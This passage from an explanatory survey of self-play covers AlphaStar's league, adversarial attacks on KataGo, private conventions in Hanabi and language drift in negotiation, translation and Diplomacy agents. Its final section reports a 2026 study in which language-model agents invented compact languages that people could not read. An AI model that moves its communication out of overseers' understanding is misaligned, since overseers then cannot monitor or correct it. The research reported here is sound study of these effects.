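Naive self-play reaches almost the same Elo as the mixed scheme, but its agents forget more. On average, a naive self-play agent had at least one past version that beat it slightly more than half the time. Some progress was therefore lost, though far less than in a complete rock-paper-scissors cycle, where the agent would lose every game to that version. Training only on past versions prevented most of the forgetting but lowered Elo by between 246 and 376 points. Agents trained with the mixed scheme learned as quickly as in self-play and could still beat their old opponents.

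### Staying close to human play

To anchor its agents to human play, AlphaStar used a network trained on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. By itself, this network ranked above 84% of human players. The main agents started from its parameters, and throughout training they were penalized for the KL divergence between their action probabilities and the network's. They also often received a summary of one human game, called a strategy statistic, which included the first 20 units and buildings, and they earned extra reward for following it.

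| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategy statistics | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of zero and the game's built-in "very easy" bot has 418. The agent trained without human data was therefore weaker than the very easy bot, at least after 10 billion steps. Starting from human play and then training without the penalty added only 84 points to the rating from imitation alone. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380.

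The penalty helped so much because it preserved strategies that reinforcement learning would have dropped too early. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them well. It therefore builds fewer of them, gets less practice, and never discovers that they could have worked, which DeepMind describes as a vicious cycle. The penalty keeps some probability on such strategies. Because its reference never changes, it also guards against gradual drift away from human play.

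The stated objective was to win, not to resemble people. Penalizing departures from human play made the training signal a slightly worse match for that objective, yet it produced agents that won more. But tying agents too closely to human play slows their improvement. In Han and colleagues' version, the main agent's openings moved steadily away from human ones despite a similar penalty and an occasional reward for following human openings. When they made the reward permanent in a two-day test, the openings stayed close to human play but the agent improved much more slowly.

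The anchor may have preserved less variety in AlphaStar than its designers intended. Han and colleagues found that in its public games, AlphaStar built the same four types of unit in every match between two Zerg players. They point out that this could be the best way to play that match-up.

### Did the league stop cycling?

Vinyals and colleagues argue that the league kept improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, they computed a Nash equilibrium over all the players created so far. The equilibrium gave old players little weight, whereas in a cycling league they would have kept returning to it as answers to new players. Player 40, for example, was part of the equilibrium from its creation on day 20 until newer agents completely dominated it five days later.

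The table of results between players supports the same conclusion. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. Exploiters, whose job was to find such cycles, appeared in about 3 million of them, and only about 200 were made up entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumber main agents, but this explains only part of the gap. If each main agent left 86 copies, as Han and colleagues estimate, roughly one in 40 trios with an exploiter forms a cycle, compared with one in 14,000 trios of main agents.

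This is good evidence that the main agents did not cycle through the strategies in the league. It cannot rule out that a strategy outside the league would beat them, because the table covers only strategies the league contained. The matches against humans don't rule that out either. AlphaStar played anonymously, and the final version played 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

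The public replays show some gaps in AlphaStar's play. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack that uses defensive towers. They attribute this to poor scouting. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the 17 strategies it used to validate the league, and the main agents' results against this set improved during training. Results against an artificial version of a strategy may therefore be a poor predictor of results against a skilled person using it.

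The main exploiters in AlphaStar's league did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues also took as a sign of robustness. This decline could mean that the main agent had few weaknesses left, or that the exploiters had become too weak to find them. Huang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league and trained it for ten days, and its exploiters also did worse over time. They then tested its main agent against every player in that league and in their own improved league. The agent's lowest win rate against any one player was 1%, a weakness that its average win rate of 70% did not reveal.

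### Better exploiters

An exploiter that has only a day or two to search the whole game may never find a complicated weakness, and the main agent keeps getting harder to beat. Liu and colleagues describe two general difficulties with growing a population this way: training often stops before a new agent has found its best response, and each new agent has to relearn basic skills. They represent the whole population with a single network that takes the desired opponent mixture as an input, so skills transfer between strategies. In their tests, this produced exploiters of strong opponents that comparable methods could not find.

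Huang and colleagues instead gave exploiters specific strategies to train on. They extracted 193 strategies from human games and tracked how often the main agent won with each one and how accurately it carried out the strategy. Some exploiters start from the current main agent and perfect a strategy that already works well. Others start from the imitation network and learn a strategy that the main agent has hardly explored, with a reward for each correct step in the build order. Each exploiter keeps its strategy until its next reset.

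After ten days of training with equal computing resources, the new main agent's worst win rate was 44%, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The new agents also learned to predict the opponent's strategy and received a reward for scouting, so the improvement was not due to the exploiters alone. In shorter tests of the exploiters by themselves, directed exploiters produced stronger main agents than exploiters that followed randomly chosen strategies.

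Huang and colleagues also ran the repeated-play test that AlphaStar lacked. Three professionals each played 20 games against the final agent. They could study replays and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. The agent won 10, 12 and 10 games. It took the lead against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. None of them found a strategy that beat it consistently, but since its win rate was falling, they might have found one in another 20 games.

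In *TStarBot-X*, the main problem was a lack of variety. Han and colleagues had roughly a fiftieth of AlphaStar's training throughput and trained only Zerg agents. After five days with AlphaStar's league setup, nearly the whole league built the same five unit types. The researchers brought the missing units back by adding exploiters that started from networks specialised in particular human strategies, and others that continued from earlier exploiters when these could still win a fair share of games.

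Their experience also shows that exploiters can distort the main agent's training. For a time, one strong exploiter walled off its base and then attacked early with aircraft. The main agent began to build anti-air defences whenever it saw a wall, even when it had seen no aircraft. This made sense in the league at the time, but it was a poor rule for playing anyone else. When several strong exploiters with similar strategies joined in quick succession, the main agent's estimates of its chances of winning changed sharply. A league can therefore pull the effective objective towards what works against its particular members, just as a single opponent can.

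Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up exploiters by using the main agent's own evaluation of the game. Until the last move, the exploiter's reward for each action is

r − αγV(s′)

where r is the ordinary reward, V(s′) is how good the main agent judges its own prospects to be in the resulting position, γ is the usual discount on later rewards and α is a small weight. An action that makes the main agent's position look worse pays off immediately, so the exploiter doesn't have to wait for the end of the match to learn whether it was useful.

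Bairamian and colleagues tested this in For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game. In 100 hours, the league produced 16 exploiters that beat the current main agent at least 85% of the time, compared with 13 from the standard method. In shorter runs, the best main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the best one trained with standard exploiters. However, V is least reliable in positions the main agent misjudges, which probably include its worst blind spots. In Connect Four, an exploiter that relied entirely on an opponent's imperfect evaluation failed to learn, so the researchers keep the real reward and set α low (0.01 in For Honor).

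### Leagues in 2026

Recent work in other games supports the idea that varied opponents help, but the benefit varies widely. *Learning to Contest* (2026) trained groups of agents to resist a free-rider that tries to take more than its share. Agents that faced a growing pool of learned exploiters had exploitability scores of 1.20 to 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for agents trained against one fixed adversary. In a fighting game, by contrast, *Reinforcement Learning* reports that newly trained exploiters scored about 0.94 against a league-trained agent and 0.95 to 1.00 against one from fictitious self-play. Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

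Some developers now add opponents from outside the learner's own history. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of opponents from the agent's past versions and the rest from a fixed pool of 20. Four of the 20 ignore other racers and only try to drive fast laps, behaviour that self-play may never produce.

*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) measured how fixed outside opponents in a league affect an agent's strength at Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Agents trained with these opponents were the hardest to beat for all four outsiders in the tests: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. Against the other trained agents, however, they finished on average 17.7th out of 20. Each training recipe had produced agents suited to the opponents they practised against. There was also no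 single ranking of the agents. Among the top 20, 15% of trios formed a cycle in which the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. In a wider tournament of 50, the agent that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten.

Leagues may also be unnecessary in some games that seem to need them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a strategy game in which players expand across a map and see only the area around their own territory. The agent played only against its current version, with no human data and no reward except for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings on the public server. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program that had used human replays and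 a small population, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

The deployed agent had a form of memory because Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates. The averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version. They suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. Averaging parameters can work here because the versions are close together in training.

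Scale may also matter. The developers of the earlier program reported that with less computing power, self-play based only on wins and losses settled into an overly aggressive strategy that was easy to exploit. The evidence for the new agent consists of ratings and match results. The player the community considers the best of all time won 67 of 256 games against it, and an opponent trained specifically to beat it might win more.

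## Weaknesses that survive self-play: the case of Go

Researchers have trained opponents of this kind against programs that play Go, where self-play has had its greatest success. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Fixed rules determine the result, so a corrupted score cannot explain any serious weaknesses that remain in a self-play program.

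The program is KataGo, an open-source engine that David Wu published in 2019. It learns much as AlphaZero does, from the results of its own games and the choices of its own search. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Volunteers' computers have generated the games for the current training run since November 2020. By 2026 the project's website listed 944 successive networks and 95 million training games.

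### Training against a frozen network

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an exploiter, which they call an adversary, against the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They froze the KataGo network so that it could not adapt. The adversary could get the network's output for any position but had no access to its parameters. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started from random play, it first faced early KataGo networks without search. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger networks and more search.

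The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few stray stones still lay in its territory. Under the rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for the whole area because of those stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

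The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to remove. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page on the project's website, reports Wu's suggestion that Go networks struggle to judge groups that loop back on themselves, which are normally very rare.

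More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

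A person can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the same attack against several other leading Go programs, so the weakness isn't specific to one network.

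The adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly, as the website's *Human games* page describes. This creates a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had proposed that cycles become rare near the highest level of play. That may still hold among players who try to play well against everyone, but KataGo lost to a weak player that had one very good trick.

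KataGo's ratings did not reveal this weakness. The project calculates them from games among its own networks, and it deliberately uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. But networks that share a blind spot will rarely expose it in one another.

### Patching the training run

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. As online players found other versions of the attack, the developers added positions for those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The rest of the training continued as before.

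This worked well against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won only about 6% of games against KataGo without search and none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched networks, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. It still used the cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later networks that had trained on the seeded positions for 12 and 17 months.

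| KataGo network | Adversary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patch | Original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained again | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would then have to take one back. The rules forbid taking it back because that would repeat an earlier board position, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such forbidden moves. A plausible explanation is that the same shape turns up in ordinary games, where the ban almost never matters. The attack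 works less well when KataGo searches more, because the mistake is only a few moves deep.

In February 2024 the developers added positions from the gift attack and the retrained cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then produced the larger-ring attack by training an earlier adversary for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's use of one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100). KataGo's own training had taken about 41,500 GPU-days. The 293 GPU-days exclude the earlier adversary's training, but even with that included, the attack took only 9% as much computation as KataGo's training.

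These weaknesses seem to predate the patches, each of which fixed one weakness and left others in place. The larger-ring adversary also beat older networks it had never trained against, and Wu found that older networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers devoted only a small share of training to these positions because they also wanted strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues tried more intensive training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it beat the new version or used up its budget. This setup resembles a league with one main agent and one exploiter.

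| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most KataGo visits in the attack's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, so this was not strategy collapse. This is probably because its training data still included games from all of them.

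Every new adversary found another version of the same attack. In round 2, the group inside the ring was very large. In rounds 4 to 6, it was small and sat on the edge of the adversary's own territory, and in round 9 it was a compact diamond. Tseng and colleagues say that anyone who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all. KataGo, however, had to learn each one more or less separately.

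The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 made little headway against KataGo. This was more likely because they got stuck in training than because KataGo was becoming robust, since the ninth adversary beat every earlier version of KataGo, including the three from those rounds. As in AlphaStar's league, an exploiter's failure was only weak evidence that the agent was strong.

The final KataGo lost 59% of games to the ninth adversary at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries without access to the intermediate versions. One started from a checkpoint that predated the cyclic attack but still found a cyclic attack. The two new adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, but it remained vulnerable.

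Attacking took 18 times as much computing power as defending. That is encouraging for anyone who needs to stop a known attack, but it also means that finding enough attacks to train against takes a lot of computing power.

### Changing the network

The network's design was another suspected cause. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu proposed that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own self-play games. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

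The network without convolutions had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had not trained against this network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits despite being a weaker player than many amateurs. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing a single opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way gives a program little reason to explore. However, they did not test a strong Go program trained in another way, and they accept that deep learning more generally could be the cause.

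Network architecture may still affect how vulnerable a Go program is to adversaries. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer blocks cut an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24%. Given KataGo's history, though, it would be premature to call the new network robust before testing it against an adversary trained to beat it.

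### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published attempt to train an adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024. Since then, the project has switched to a new, larger network for self-play, in April 2026, and released networks based on transformers later that year. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the strongest of these misreads complicated fights less often. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training to fix blind spots continued through 2025, and Go networks in general are still weak with very large groups. None of this shows how the current program would do against a newly trained adversary, but every earlier version lost to one, so it would be surprising if this one didn't.

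In a well-publicised match in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and building secure territory, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The result is not evidence either way on whether weaknesses survive self-play, because Shin won through good play with a handicap, whereas Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and won by exploiting a blind spot.

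### Missing practice or the wrong objective?

One explanation is that the objective never drifted and KataGo lacked practice. The scoring was always correct, since a game lost to the cyclic attack counted as a loss. When training included the relevant positions, KataGo learned to handle them within months, without any change to the reward. Older networks had the same blind spots, which also suggests an old gap in its knowledge rather than a gradual departure from playing to win.

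Wang and colleagues found that the attack on the 2022 network also worked on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but transferred poorly to a much earlier one. The later networks were therefore more vulnerable to this attack than the early one. This may only mean that the early network played in a way the attack didn't exploit, since an adversary trained against that network beat it by other means.

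The other explanation is that self-play rewarded KataGo for beating players like itself, which is not quite the same as winning at Go. As an invented example, suppose that a certain kind of position arises in one self-play game in 100,000, and that KataGo always makes a losing mistake in it. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate in self-play by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. The gain would probably be even smaller, because the self-play opponent has the same blind spot and may not exploit the mistake. But against an opponent who can force the position and exploit the mistake, KataGo would lose every game. Starting 0.08% of self-play games from such positions would make them about 80 times as common.

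These explanations are closely related, because the opponents largely determine which positions a program practises. The program lacked the practice it needed because the effective objective gave that practice almost no value. The stated and effective objectives therefore differed from the start, and correct scoring did not narrow the gap. There is little sign that the gap widened over the generations.

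But neither explanation fully accounts for the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues supplied both the missing positions and a different opponent, and KataGo still failed on variants that a human would recognise at once. It also generalised poorly from what it had practised.

How much this matters depends on what KataGo is used for. Most of its users want to analyse ordinary games, and for them strength everywhere else may make up for a weakness that almost never comes up. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness. Their final version lost 66% of its games against the network it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits.

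## Private conventions and language drift in cooperative self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent, including those that play nothing like its training partners. KataGo has not reached such a strategy, but better training could bring it closer. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power. A cooperative game can have many equilibria with equally good scores, and each works only if everyone follows it. Language is their clearest example, since agents that learned to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

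### Two codes that both work

In an invented game, a sender sees a card that is either red or blue and presses one of two buttons. A receiver sees only which button it was and names a colour. Both earn a point if the colour is right. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed might end like this:

| | Sender sees red | Sender sees blue | Receiver's answer to button 1 | Receiver's answer to button 2 |
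|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | Button 1 | Button 2 | Red | Blue |
| Run B | Button 2 | Button 1 | Blue | Red |

Within each run, the sender and receiver score 100%. If run A's sender plays with run B's receiver, a red card leads to button 1 and the answer "blue", and a blue card leads to button 2 and the answer "red". The pair scores 0%, which is worse than guessing.

Which code a run ends up with depends on chance. If the sender happens to use A's code 51% of the time early in training, the receiver scores slightly more by reading the buttons A's way. Once the receiver does so more often, the sender also scores more by using A's code. The scoring rule never changes, but the effective objective drifts from using any shared code to using this one.

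Both runs are Nash equilibria with an exploitability of zero. That is enough in a two-player zero-sum game, where a player can use its strategy from any equilibrium and be safe whichever equilibrium the opponent follows. Here, partners following different equilibria can fail to coordinate. With ten colours and ten buttons there are about 3.6 million perfect codes, and two picked at random agree on average on one colour in ten.

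### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, in rank order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can give each other a limited number of hints about the colour or rank of cards. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention, in which a "blue" hint means that the partner should play their leftmost card. This works well between copies of the same agent but confuses any other partner.

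Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the problem using cross-play, the average score when agents from separate training runs play together. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the random seed and the network design. The base method, SAD, was the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi at the time.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
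|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have no reason to prefer one method to another.

Other-play changes what the agents maximise. If J(π¹, π²) is the expected score of two policies together, self-play maximises J(π¹, π²) and other-play maximises

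E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the five colours, separately for each player. If one player hints "blue", the other may see a hint about green, so a convention that depends on blue no longer pays.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one and earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and agents from separate runs then match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that a stranger can single out. The method needs an option that stands out in this way. The game with two buttons has none, and no policy can average more than 50% once the partner's labels are random.

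Other-play also removes only the conventions that its relabellings disrupt. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works however the colours are shuffled.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. Too many mistakes ended 85% of the games with the self-play agent early, compared with 45% of those with the other-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so good scores with such similar agents are weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

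A larger population does not solve the problem by itself. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents together, and cross-play scores stayed low. New members of a StarCraft league help because they exploit weaknesses in other agents, but agents that train together in a cooperative game can all adopt the same convention.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) went further than other-play by training agents, in the method's basic version, to use no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. The gap between self-play and cross-play nearly vanished, but the self-play score was about three and a half points lower. With a bot that imitates human players, the new agents scored only slightly higher than other-play agents, at 13.10 against 12.18. They had not learned human conventions, although they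 had no private ones to cause confusion.

Researchers have since made the tests stricter. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tests other-play in the cooperative game Yokai by pairing agents that differ in implementation as well as seed. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write programs that play Hanabi with independently written partners. Their instructions are to maximize the score with those partners, which they cannot measure while they work, and to use self-play scores only as a check on basic competence.

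### Agents that started with English

Agents trained on human text start with a convention that people share, and further training can erode it. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained a small network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls. They then improved it with reinforcement learning by having it negotiate with another copy of itself for points based on the items it won. When both copies learned, their messages diverged from human language, though the paper does not quantify the divergence. To limit this, the researchers froze the partner and added one update on human dialogues after every four updates on the reward.

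| | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the frozen partner (out of 10) | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Score against people (out of 10) | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| Perplexity on human messages | 5.47 | 5.86 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower values here mean more human-like language. The agents' English stayed mostly intact, but their gain in score did not carry over to play with people. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, which worked on the frozen partner but made people walk away. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) later reported that, in a modified version of this game, self-play made language models' dialogues less varied and did not appear to teach them negotiating tactics.

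Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a task that makes drift easy to measure. One agent translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. Both start as ordinary translators, but during further training the reward depends only on the German, so the English is free to change. Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

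Their remedy added two rewards for the first agent. One came from a language model and was higher for fluent English. Fluency alone does not preserve meaning, since "democracy is a political system" is fluent but does not describe an image of two elephants and a lion. The other reward therefore came from a model that scored grounding, which is how well the English matched the image.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used the same task but changed the training loop instead of the reward. In each generation, a copy of the student, called the teacher, trains on the task for 4,000 steps, during which its English starts to drift. The teacher then translates a set of captions, and the student imitates those translations for only 200 steps. The German translator adapts to the student for another 300 steps, and the cycle repeats.

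| Study | Training | Task score (German) | Language score (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Before joint training | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| | Task reward only | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| | Task and fluency | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| | Task, fluency and grounding | 28.08 | 24.75 |
| Lu and colleagues | Before joint training | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| | Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.5 |
| | Task reward plus human translations | 27.35 | 29.73 |
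| | Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 |

With the task reward alone, German improved by 8 to 11 points while English lost about half its score. Part of the English loss in the second study came from overly long messages. When Lu and colleagues limited message length, the English score fell only to 23.41. The first study limited length throughout, and most of its recovery in English came from the fluency reward. Adding grounding to the fluency reward raised the English score by about another point. Without the fluency reward, grounding raised it only from 12.38 to 14.20.

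Keeping the language close to English didn't hurt task performance, and in both studies the best German came from a method that did this. But too strong a constraint lowered performance. When Lu and colleagues gave human translations five times the weight, the German score fell to 24.64.

It is surprising that seeded iterated learning limits drift, because the student sees only text written by a teacher that has already drifted. Lu and colleagues explain that brief imitation passes on the regular patterns of the language and leaves out most of the teacher's quirks. In most rounds, a separate language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. But the protection ended when the researchers switched back to ordinary training. Whether they switched after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the language score dropped sharply while the task score kept rising.

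Average scores also hide some bad failures on rare words. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the student produced "a man that the datawall of the datad". Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that training with human translations mixed in can collapse at a late stage, and that seeded iterated learning makes the agents worse at predicting real human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

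### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one can win, but players need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so they must cooperate through their moves. If one player orders a unit to support another's attack, the two orders must match exactly.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play with no human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. An opponent trained against DORA won 90.5% of the time, but people did not find this exploitable weakness.

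The same approach gave a different result with seven players, where equally good players average 14.3%. One DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORA agents scored 1.1%. DORA therefore played well mainly when the other players were also DORA agents. Even two DORA runs with different random seeds were as incompatible as the two codes in the button game. A single agent from one run scored 3.2% or 7.5% among six from the other, depending on which run it came from.

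Starting from human play helped, but the benefit faded with further self-play. During training, the best agent of this kind considered only moves proposed by a fixed model that imitated human players. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. Without the fixed proposals, the score had fallen to 20.5% by 100,000 updates.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues added a permanent anchor. Each player i maximises

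uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the expected game score, D is the KL divergence and τᵢ is a fixed policy that imitates human players. AlphaStar's penalty towards human play has a similar form, though its main benefit was to keep useful strategies from disappearing. Here the purpose is to remain a player that people can work with. The weight λ varies at random during training, so the agent meets partners that range from very human-like to mostly concerned with winning. In actual games the agent uses a low λ itself, which lets it play strongly while still expecting human behaviour from others.

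The researchers tested two versions, both called Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent. The Elo rankings include the 43 players, human or agent, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Training | Elo rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human anchor | 1 | 27% |
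| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to imitated human play | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 32 | 13% |

Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players.

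### Unreadable messages in 2026

The translation and negotiation agents were tiny by current standards, and modern language models start with a much firmer grasp of English. They can still abandon it when rewarded for doing so. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models a fictional medical emergency. One agent saw an alien patient's symptoms, the other had the treatment instructions, and every character they sent used up time. The study ran 120 simulations of 15 rounds with GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

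The messages had an average perplexity of 320 under GPT-2, an older model of English, when the agents had a limit of 2,000 characters and could not confer between rounds. The average rose to about 1,700 when the limit was 150 characters and the agents held a discussion after some rounds. The agents had agreed on compact languages that had their own grammar and that people could not understand. They could also use these languages to describe combinations they had not seen before.

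The agents learned the languages within their conversation history, without any weight changes, so these experiments don't show drift from one trained generation to the next. But a newcomer that replaced one of the agents could learn the language by reading earlier messages and actions, without seeing the discussions that defined it. Weaker models that never invented a language could also learn one this way.

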